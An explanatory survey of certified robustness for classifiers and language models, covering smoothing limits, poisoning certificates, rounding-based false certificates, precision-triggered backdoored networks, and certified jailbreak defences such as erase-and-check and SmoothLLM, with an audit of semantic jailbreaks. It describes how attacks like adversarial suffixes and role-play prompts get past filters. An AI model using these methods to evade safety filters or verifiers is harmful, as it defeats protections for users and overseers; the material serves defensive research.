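Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning class's share of the vote. Converting this to a per-value radius divides it by √d, where d is the number of input values. Three groups published results in 2020 suggesting that other kinds of noise are unlikely to avoid this reduction.

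The simplest proof is in Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. It considers a base model whose output depends only on the sum of the pixel values. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value changes the sum by a random amount with standard deviation σ√d, because the contributions partly cancel. An attacker who adds ε to every value moves the sum by εd, with no cancellation, so an ε of about σ/√d is enough to match the standard deviation of the noise in the sum. Using a different kind of independent noise makes little difference, because a sum of many independent numbers is close to Gaussian.

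If a 224 × 224 image has two possible classes and the winning class gets 99% of the vote under noise with σ = 0.5, Gaussian noise certifies changes of up to 0.76/255 to each pixel value. By Kumar and colleagues' bound, no other symmetric, continuous noise with the same standard deviation, added independently to each pixel value, can certify more than 2.3/255.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) also covers noise that is correlated between pixels. It proves that noise can guarantee a fixed per-value radius for every base model only if its variance grows in proportion to d on at least 99% of the values. To certify 8/255 on the same image with 99% of the vote, Gaussian noise would need σ = 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white.

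Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, reach a similar conclusion even when the noise may depend on the input. Their theorem assumes that for any two inputs separated by a distance of at least 1, some base model can still tell them apart after the noise is added. This assumption, which they call very mild, is stronger than it looks for per-value changes, because it includes pairs of images that differ in a single pixel value. Images of different classes are usually easier to tell apart, because they differ in many pixels and a classifier can average over those to cancel much of the noise.

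A picture can be enlarged without shrinking the per-value radius. If each pixel becomes a block of 7 × 7 identical pixels, √d is seven times as large, but the classifier can tolerate seven times as much noise by averaging over each block. The radius shrinks with the number of pixels only if the noise level stays fixed. Real photographs at higher resolution fall between these two cases, because some of the extra pixels carry detail that the classifier needs.

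For Euclidean distance, the apparent shrinking of certified radii as the dimension d grows comes mostly from how researchers write the formula. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper limit of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains about a share p of the noise, and concludes that the certified radius shrinks as d grows. But for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, that ball's radius is roughly σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ for any large number of pixels.

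All these barriers apply to certificates that use only the vote shares, so avoiding them requires more information about the base model. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) prove that measuring the vote under several kinds of noise can bring the certificate as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The extra noise is used only to compute the certificate, so it does not reduce accuracy. However, the number of noise distributions their proof needs grows exponentially with d.

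Larger certified radii seem possible. Ettedgui and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise drawn uniformly from a ball. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the vote for one class rose when they made the ball slightly larger, which cannot happen where the usual certificate is exact.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) combines the vote shares with a limit on the base model's Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply its output can change. This gives larger radii if the limit is known, but computing this constant exactly for a network is NP-hard. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead adds the noise in a lower-dimensional space, after removing features that carry little information but leave the classifier open to attack. Most of the progress in the previous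 section's tables came from better denoisers and classifiers, which raise the correct class's share of the vote at the same noise level.

### Limits of the task

Some errors are unavoidable because the classes overlap. Suppose two equally common classes each produce a normally distributed measurement with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is −2 for one class and 2 for the other. The best classifier puts the boundary at 0 and is right 97.7% of the time. Its 2.3% error rate is the Bayes error, the lowest that any classifier can achieve.

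An attack can lower the best accuracy that any classifier can achieve. Suppose a classifier must tell apart two equally common classes using one measurement, which is normally distributed in each class with standard deviation 1 and has means of −2 and 2. Without an attack, the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker can move the measurement by 1, they can shift every example towards the other class, so that the means become −1 and 1, and no classifier can be right more than 84.1% of the time. More generally, if two inputs with different labels are less than 2ε apart, a classifier cannot be both correct and robust at radius ε on both, because the point halfway between them is within ε of each and would need both labels.

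Having many inputs can make the overlap worse. Suppose there are 10,000 independent measurements, each with a mean of 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, and again a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, a classifier that uses all of them can be right 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.02 toward the other class can make the two classes identical, so that no classifier can do better than chance.

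The only way around a Bayes-error bound is to change the task, for example by using sharper images or merging similar classes. It's hard to say how much the bound matters for photographs, because no one knows their true distribution and any estimate depends on a model of it.

Concentration of measure is a separate argument, and it applies even if the classes do not overlap. In many distributions with a large number of dimensions, any region that contains a noticeable share of the points is close to almost all of them. Suppose the pixel values were independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 0.5, and a classifier was wrong on a share q of inputs. The share of inputs within Euclidean distance r of an error would then be at least

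Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/0.5).

If the error rate q is 1%, half of all inputs lie within 1.2 of an error. If q is one in a million, that distance is only 2.4, although two random inputs with 150,528 values are typically 274 apart. A classifier would have to make almost no errors to be robust at a large radius.

The formula requires data that are spread out in this way. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, call this property isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a limited slope is nearly constant over most of the data. Gaussian noise has this property, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere. Photographs are very different from noise because their pixels are strongly related, so they vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 such directions for ImageNet.

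People are the best evidence against the strongest versions of both arguments, which would limit a human viewer as much as a network. People still recognise photographs after each pixel value changes by 8/255 or 16/255, far beyond the radii that researchers can certify on large images. The classes therefore can't overlap much at that distance, except for pictures that were already ambiguous. Photographs also can't be spread like Gaussian noise, unless people make almost no mistakes. This evidence is incomplete, because researchers can't compute the gradient of a person's judgement and so can't attack people as directly as networks. It also concerns only robustness, and Brau and colleagues point out that a model can be robust without offering any way to certify its robustness.

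### Network size and training data

If robust classification is possible, today's networks may simply be too small for it. Bubeck and Sellke prove a law that links size to smoothness. Take n training examples with d input values each, and a network with p parameters. If the network fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

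√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. A network with about n parameters can fit the data, but a network that does so with a small Lipschitz constant needs about nd, which is d times as many.

The proof first bounds the chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n examples with random labels of 1 and −1. To fit them, the function has to be near 1 on about half of the examples and near −1 on the rest. By isoperimetry it is nearly constant over most of the data, so at least one of those values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance of fitting all n examples is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

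Bubeck and Sellke apply it to real data by replacing d with an estimate of the number of directions in which the data vary. For MNIST they estimate 15 to 150 directions, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet they get 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with at most a billion in the robust networks of 2021. They call the comparison highly speculative.

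The ImageNet figure is very uncertain. It is based on 14 million images, but most ImageNet classifiers train on a subset of about 1.3 million, which would require about a tenth as many parameters. If the data vary in 40 directions, as estimated, even the full collection would need only about 560 million parameters. LipNeXt has two billion and still certifies only 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1. So either the data vary in many more than 40 directions, or something other than size is limiting the network.

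Results from scaling don't settle the matter, because the law is about fitting the training data, while certified accuracy is measured on new images. LipNeXt's certified accuracy rises only slowly as the network grows, although under the law sixteen times as many parameters would permit a Lipschitz constant a quarter as large. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function with about nd parameters that fits any labels by storing every training example and putting a small bump around each, but it would be useless on new images. Size is therefore necessary under the law's assumptions, but not sufficient. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, cites a family of simple models that remain non-robust however large they get.

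The law also depends on how the data are distributed. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and obtains two weaker bounds. One is about √(n/p), which is weak once a network has more parameters than training examples. The other grows like n^(1/d), which is only 1.02 for 14 million images in a thousand dimensions. The need for d times as many parameters therefore depends on the same kind of assumption as the concentration argument.

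Peter's result lies between these cases. It covers data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The original law still holds for such data if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. A network with close to nd parameters is far above that limit, and there the bound weakens to about n√d/p, so the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit falls from about nd to about n√d. Peter constructs a case where the weaker bound is correct up to a constant factor. With Bubeck and Sellke's other assumptions for ImageNet, this would reduce the requirement from 10–100 billion parameters to roughly a billion or less.

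Bubeck and Sellke show that training a large network and then distilling it into a small one improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size. The law does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise in the labels, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early helped.

More data may also help, even though the law requires more parameters as n grows. Wu, Huang and Zhang cite a 2018 proof that, for two overlapping Gaussian classes, learning to resist per-value changes can take about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, √d is about 55. LipNeXt certified more CIFAR-10 images with generated training images and a larger network, but that result doesn't separate the effect of the added data from that of the larger network.

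People are no counterexample to the law. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, about a thousand times the highest estimate for ImageNet.

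## What a valid certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one trained network, one input and one perturbation set. An attacker can look for changes outside that set, choose inputs that get no certificate, or tamper with the training data. Some published certificates have also been false because the program that issued them had a bug or ignored rounding errors.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

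Moving an image slightly can change it by a very large amount under the usual measures of distance. If the left half of a 224 × 224 image is black and the right half is white, moving it one pixel to the right turns a column of 224 pixels from white to black, which changes 672 colour values from 1 to 0. The Euclidean length of this change is √672, or about 26, while few certified radii on ImageNet exceed 3. A sticker covering 1% of the image is also well outside those radii, and a new object in the scene usually changes far more pixels than such a sticker.

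Developers can sometimes include such changes in the perturbation set, as one benchmark in the 2026 verification competition did for camera motion. But each new set requires its own proof, and an attacker can still use any kind of change the developer left out.

A perturbation set can also be so large that it includes changes that should alter the answer. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions, which is harmful but arguably becomes harmless when the user adds "Do not answer this". A filter certified against that addition would have to give both versions the same verdict.

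### Inputs without a certificate

In the standard setup that Zargarbashi and colleagues describe, the system tries to certify every input it receives, including any that an attacker may already have changed. It answers if the certificate reaches the required radius r, and otherwise abstains. This protects against any change of length up to r, because the original input is then within r of the received one and must get the same answer.

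Many inputs fail this test even when no attacker has altered them. In the ImageNet experiment with standard smoothing, a system that refuses every input that fails would refuse three images in ten, even at a radius of 0.14.

An attacker can make the system abstain on more inputs without changing its answer. The linear classifier from the first section certifies the input (3, 2) with radius 2.4. If the system requires a radius of 1.5, a change of length 1 towards the boundary leaves a radius of 1.4, and the system abstains. A change of length r can shorten the certified radius by up to r. If the system also requires a radius of r, an input must start with a radius of 2r to guarantee a certified answer after the attack.

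With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 gave a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 43% of images, but of at least 1 on only 22%. If a system answers only when the radius is at least 0.5, an attacker who can make changes of that length might stop it from answering on about half of the images it would otherwise get right.

When an attacker makes a certified system decline to answer, the harm depends on the fallback. If the system hands the input to a second model without certificates, the attacker only has to fool that model. If it hands the input to a person, the attacker can send more inputs than that person can review. Some systems, such as one steering a car, can't decline to answer.

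Certified accuracy is also an average, so it can hide inputs with very weak guarantees. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) picked CIFAR-10 training images that seemed closest to the boundary between two classes, relabelled them as the runner-up class and trained certified defences on the result. With smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.061 for the mislabelled images and 0.449 for ordinary ones. With CROWN-IBP, about 4.6% of the mislabelled images got no certificate. Small radii are expected because the images were chosen as likely to be fragile, but the overall accuracy figures barely changed.

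### Large certificates for the wrong class

A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but a wrong answer can be stable too. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that looks for wrong answers with large certificates. For a smoothed classifier, the attack makes 400 noisy copies of an image and adjusts the image step by step until most of the copies get the same wrong label.

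The change has to be larger than the certified radius, so the attack makes it hard to see in other ways. It penalises changes that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, shift the overall colour, or affect red, green and blue differently. The result resembles a soft shadow, and Ghiasi and colleagues call the method the Shadow Attack. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered photograph of a black swan "hook".

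The table gives the average certified radii for unaltered images and for the attacked versions.

| Data | σ | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper describes the attacked radii as larger on average, but on ImageNet they are larger only at the lowest noise level, and barely. To save time, the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so an attacker who tried more might do better. On CIFAR-10, the attack also worked against networks trained with CROWN-IBP. At a radius of 8/255, eight large networks on average gave correct, certified answers for 28.8% of unaltered images and wrong, certified answers for 32.7% of attacked ones.

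These certificates are all valid. If one image has a certified radius of 0.47 and another has a different label and a radius of 0.65, the certified balls around them cannot overlap, so the images must be at least 1.12 apart. A change of that length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only about 5/255. The certificates therefore don't rule out a small change that gives an image a different label and a larger radius, so a system can't treat a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

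Certificates can also help an attacker find small changes that fool a classifier. An attacker who sees a certified radius of 0.5 knows that no change smaller than that will work. If they then find a misclassified input with a certified radius of 0.2, they can move it 0.2 back towards the original and still be sure of fooling the classifier. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates. The attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median length of the changes by more than 10%.

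### False certificates

The simplest cause of a false certificate is a bug. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that certifies networks from their Lipschitz constants. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network's answers stayed essentially the same. But the program calculated a far smaller Lipschitz constant and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

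They then wrote their own certifier and proved its code correct. That removes bugs of this kind, but the proof still assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, and computers round. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, while double precision gives 1. For the same reason, the order of additions can change the result.

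Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding against a complete verifier:

1. They dimmed a test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust.
2. They had the verifier find the allowed change that brought the margin closest to zero.
3. They added random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels until the running network gave a different answer.

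The attack was tried on 32 images from each of two data sets, with five common ways of running the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases, it produced an adversarial image where the verifier had ruled one out. CROWN certified none of the dimmed MNIST images, because its looser bounds cannot certify an image so close to failing.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside the computed radius. Their attack succeeded more than half the time on random linear classifiers, whose exact radius formula leaves no slack, and up to 15% of the time on an MNIST network. For these results, the length of the change was also computed with rounded arithmetic. With a strict upper limit on the length, the success rates were lower but still above zero. Subtracting a fixed amount such as 0.1 from every radius does not reliably fix the problem,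 because the rounding error depends on the number of inputs and operations.

Both attacks target the edge of what the certificate covers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much rounding matters elsewhere. Murray attacked the certifier with the verified code and found false certificates for ordinary networks only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, Murray attacked every certified test image and found no false certificates.

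An attacker who can set the network's weights does much better. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled the addition in the output layer. This would change almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so the network loses the fine detail of its scores. It still classified 98.3% of test images correctly, and 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. The same trick made 2.5% of certificates false on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. These figures are minimums, since the search could have missed some false certificates.

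Szász and colleagues went further and built networks with a hidden backdoor that rounding switches on. One network contains a unit that detects the computer's precision by calculating a sum like the one above. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another network's accuracy depended on the order of additions. On a graphics card, it classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. All ten verifier set-ups they ran missed the precision backdoor.

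So rounding is a minor concern for a developer who trained the network, but a serious one for someone who downloads a network and relies on a verifier to check it. Murray's repair for simple networks calculates the worst rounding error anywhere in the ball and requires that much extra margin. It takes milliseconds per input and reduces certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried to verify the network's program code directly and concluded that existing tools can't yet handle the scale.

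Earlier verification competitions had a related problem because they let a counterexample break the stated limits by a small tolerance. Suppose the margin is 1.00005 − x, and x may range from 0 to 1. The margin is positive throughout this range, so the network is robust, and one tool could correctly prove it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit x = 1.0001, where the margin is negative, as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues point out that the rules could then count both answers as correct.

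In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to obey its limits exactly. They run the network on that input with fixed software and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, as it would for x = 1 in the example, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed software also rounds.

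The competition uses SoundnessBench to catch false proofs that would otherwise go unnoticed. This benchmark is a set of networks with counterexamples planted where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. A tool that reports a proof on one of these networks probably has a bug, according to Kaulen and colleagues' account of the 2025 competition.

### Tampered training data

The certificates above treat the network's weights as fixed. If an attacker has slipped mislabelled images into the training data, the network may learn the wrong answer and receive a large certificate for it. This attack, called poisoning, requires a different kind of certificate, which measures how many training examples an attacker can alter without changing the answer on a given input.

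The leading method splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each group and answers by majority vote. The rule for splitting must not depend on anything the attacker can change. Each training example then affects only one model, so altering it can change only one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote, with 70 for "cat", 20 for "dog" and 10 for other classes. At worst, each altered example turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. After 24 such changes "cat" still leads by 46 to 44, and after 25 the vote is tied. The certificate therefore covers 24 altered examples, or 25 if ties go to "cat", however drastically the attacker alters each one.

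With more groups, the attacker has to overturn more votes, but each model learns from less data. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 1,000 groups leaves 50 images per model. If the attacker can change only labels, the small groups are less of a problem, because all the models can share features learned from the images without their labels.

The vote count assumes that one altered example is always enough to change a model's vote, which is very pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels the attacker would have to flip in each group to change its model's vote. If five models vote four to one for "cat", the attacker has to change two votes, so the simple count certifies the result against one flipped label. If changing each vote takes ten flips,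 the attacker needs 20, so the exact certificate covers 19.

On CIFAR-10, ten groups with this calculation tolerated up to 26.5% more flipped labels for the median test image than 1,000 groups with the simple count. That removes much of the reason for training so many models. But the exact calculation applies only to infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to simpler models called kernel methods. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have to use looser bounds for networks of ordinary width.

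Those bounds come from a method, introduced in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, that tracks every value the network's weights could reach during training if the attacker altered some of the data. The method doesn't change the model or how the model learns. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the ranges of possible weight values can become too wide to be useful after only a few training steps, especially with many classes.

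In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) try to cover both poisoning and changes to the input at test time with one method. They treat training as a system that moves from one state to the next, and look for a barrier, a function that starts below zero, cannot rise above zero as training proceeds, and is above zero in every unsafe state. If such a function exists, training never reaches an unsafe state. They estimate the barrier from samples, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, not with certainty. They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

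They describe this as the first unified framework for both kinds of attack, but *FullCert* (2024) had already offered a deterministic certificate covering both training and use. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, by Taheri and Zamani, extends the barrier method to training that involves random choices, as nearly all training does.

Most poisoning certificates cover one test input at a time, which can make an attacker look stronger than they are. An attacker who can change the answer on any one of 1,000 images by altering 25 training examples may not be able to change all 1,000 answers with the same 25. Siu Pei Ooi, in a project at Imperial College London, proposes certificates that cover many inputs at once to correct this.

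### Does certification provide security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that current guarantees may amount to "security theater". Their central complaint, which they call detection without distinction, is that an attacked input can have a certified radius too, as experiments by Ghiasi and colleagues demonstrate. The radius is only a distance within which the class does not change, but researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which suggests that the input itself is clean.

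Cullen and colleagues illustrate the point with a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the vote whatever the input. Smoothing would certify every input at a radius of 0.67σ, yet with ten equally common classes the classifier would be right only 10% of the time. They conclude that a user learns something reliable only when an input has no certificate. They also worry that developers who believe in the guarantee will neglect other security measures, and they want only trusted users to see the certificates.

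The best reply is that a certificate is useful even though it can't detect an attack. If the attacker's change is no larger than r and the system only answers inputs with a certified radius of at least r, every answer it gives is the one it would have given without the attacker. An answer may still be wrong, but only where it would have been wrong anyway. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the limit, so the disagreement is mostly about whether real attackers stay within it and whether users will remember that the guarantee depends on it.

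The guarantee has held up well in tests within its limit. Jung and Szyller looked for attacks within the certified radii of their deliberately fragile images and found none. The known failures come from bugs and rounding, which better programs can fix. By contrast, most of the uncertified defences that Athalye and colleagues examined failed against the first serious attempt to break them.

Cullen and colleagues also suggest that certificates may make a system less secure because attackers can learn from them, but the evidence for this is weaker. An attack that uses certificates finds somewhat smaller changes, but a valid certificate still rules out any successful change inside its radius. Hiding the certificates seems sensible, though an attacker who knows the network can usually calculate them.

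The reply is strongest where the developer can enforce the limit. A developer can't stop an attacker from changing an image by more than r before sending it in, but can refuse to accept more than 20 training examples from any one contributor. A certificate that covers 24 altered examples then holds whatever any one contributor submits, provided contributors can't open several accounts or work together.

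## Guarantees for language models, and proofs that filters must fail

To certify a language model, researchers have to choose a perturbation set, and no choice is as natural for text as a small change to every pixel is for images. A chatbot's users write the whole prompt, so a developer can't keep them close to an approved wording.

Certified defences for language models delete, replace or hide pieces of text, and measure an attack by how many pieces it changes. This count is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Replacing one token is the smallest possible edit, but it can make a safe request harmful, as when "stop" becomes "start" in "How do I stop a forest fire?" Meanwhile, "How do I start a forest fire?" and "What is the best way to set woodland alight?" mean the same thing but have no words in common, so counting changed tokens puts them as far apart as possible.

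### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with an attacker who takes a harmful prompt and adds up to d tokens at the end. Their defence, erase-and-check, uses a filter, which is a program that labels a text harmful or safe:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to d.
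3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added 20 tokens, deleting the last 20 leaves the original harmful prompt. If the filter flags that prompt, erase-and-check also blocks the attacked version, whatever the 20 tokens were. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 suffixes of that length, and erase-and-check needs 21 runs of the filter to guard against all of them.

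The certified accuracy is the share of plain harmful prompts that the filter flags. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts when told to act as the filter. DistilBERT, a small text classifier trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test prompts. Without the deletions, an automated attack got every harmful prompt past the DistilBERT filter by adding 20 tokens.

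Flagging one shortened version of a prompt is enough to block it, because attackers have no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

The drawback is false alarms. Each shortened version of a safe prompt gives the filter another chance to be wrong, and the shortened version can itself be harmful. Deleting the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves a request that the filter should block. With up to 30 deletions, erase-and-check still passed at least 97% of safe prompts, but these prompts averaged only about 15 tokens. To cover a 1,000-token suffix on a long document, erase-and-check would have to run the filter up to 1,000 extra times, and a single false alarm would block the document.

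The number of versions also grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. For one inserted block, it is roughly d times the length of the prompt. For scattered tokens, erase-and-check has to try every subset, or about 1.3 billion runs for a 100-token prompt with six added tokens. Even on the short test prompts, the fast DistilBERT filter took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

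The certificate also depends on the filter flagging the original prompt. The 92% figure comes from a list of blunt requests, such as one for a bomb-making tutorial. A reworded request counts as a new original prompt, so the guarantee applies only if the filter flags the new wording.

### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts the voting idea from randomized smoothing. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and runs the language model on all of them. A separate judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of those, and otherwise it returns a harmless one.

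They designed it to defend against GCG, an automated attack that uses gradients to find a gibberish suffix that makes the model comply. Some ways of changing 10% of the suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

The certificate assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change. The rest is counting. Suppose the prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 are the attacker's suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random. On average 10 of the changes fall in the suffix. Their number follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing 24 balls without replacement from 100 red and 140 white ones. If k is 6, the changes break the attack in a given copy with probability a = 97.8%, ignoring the small chance that a random replacement is the same character. SmoothLLM then gives a harmless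 answer with probability

sum of C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N − t), for t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With ten copies, the defence fails less than once in ten million attempts.

That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption. An ordinary certificate covers every input in the perturbation set, but this one covers only fragile suffixes, and nobody can check whether a suffix not yet written will be fragile. Taken literally, the assumption is also very hard to satisfy. If two working suffixes of the same length differ in k or more characters, neither is k-unstable, because turning one into the other changes at least k characters without stopping the attack.

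Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how GCG's success rate on Llama 2 falls as more characters of the suffix change. The rate fell gradually and levelled off above zero, roughly following 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. For ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6, which makes a at least 0.95 × 97.8% = 92.9% in the example above. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of defence, but by their formula two copies give 99.5%, since a tie counts as harmless.

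These numbers are too optimistic, because ε is an average over many suffixes and the formula requires it to hold for each one. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any change and the other 95% never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but adding copies no longer helps, because the 5% succeed every time. An attacker would look for those suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only two attacks on two small models, and assumed an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

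A successor called DR-Smoothing repairs each altered copy, for example by paraphrasing it, before the model sees it. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, prove that the vote refuses a prompt with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

For ε = 5%, the required refusal rate is 89% with ten copies and 62% with a hundred. This guarantee covers only the voting. It assumes that the model will refuse copies of a new attack at that rate.

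### Hiding tokens at random

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, avoid assumptions about how fragile an attack is. Each copy shows the model only k randomly chosen tokens of the user's N-token message, and the copies vote on whether to refuse or comply. If an attacker replaces r tokens, some copies contain none of the replaced ones and look exactly as they did before. Their share is

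ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

The attacker might control every vote in the other copies. At worst, the leading answer loses a share 1 − ρ of the votes and its rival gains the same share, so the result is safe if the lead was more than 2(1 − ρ). The published proof reaches this condition, but the theorem and the procedure that computes the radii use a threshold of 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1.

This error invalidates the main results. In the recommended setting each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for a single replaced token. The theorem as stated then requires a lead of only 0.4, but the proof requires 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the proof certifies nothing. If a model always refuses unless its input contains one special token, an attacker who replaces another token with that one changes the vote in 70% of the copies and wins, even though the lead was 1. Cheng and colleagues describe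 this kind of model themselves, to argue that nobody can improve their bound.

The reported average certified radius in this setting is 14.6 tokens, but even the mistaken condition can't give a radius above 7, because with 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the proven lead can't exceed 0.99986. The proof also compares messages of equal length, so it doesn't cover an added suffix.

A corrected version could certify some replacements, but each copy would have to keep less than half of the message to cover one replaced token, about 13% to cover five and about 3% to cover twenty. When Cheng and colleagues kept 10%, the model scored 34% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would give 25%. It scored 68% when they kept 90%.

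The defence may still be useful without a certificate. In their tests it reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%.

### An audit with ordinary language

These certificates cover only attacks that add or change a limited number of characters or tokens. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested such defences on semantic jailbreaks. These are fluent prompts that work through their meaning, for instance by setting up a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, and they have no separate part that a defence could cut out. The table shows how many of 100 such prompts succeeded on six models that anyone can download.

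| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

On average, neither defence made a noticeable difference. Changing a few characters doesn't alter the meaning of a role-play scenario, so SmoothLLM's copies still carry the original request. Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Three defences without certificates for jailbreaks gave averages between 10.7% and 16.0%. The choice of model mattered far more than the defence.

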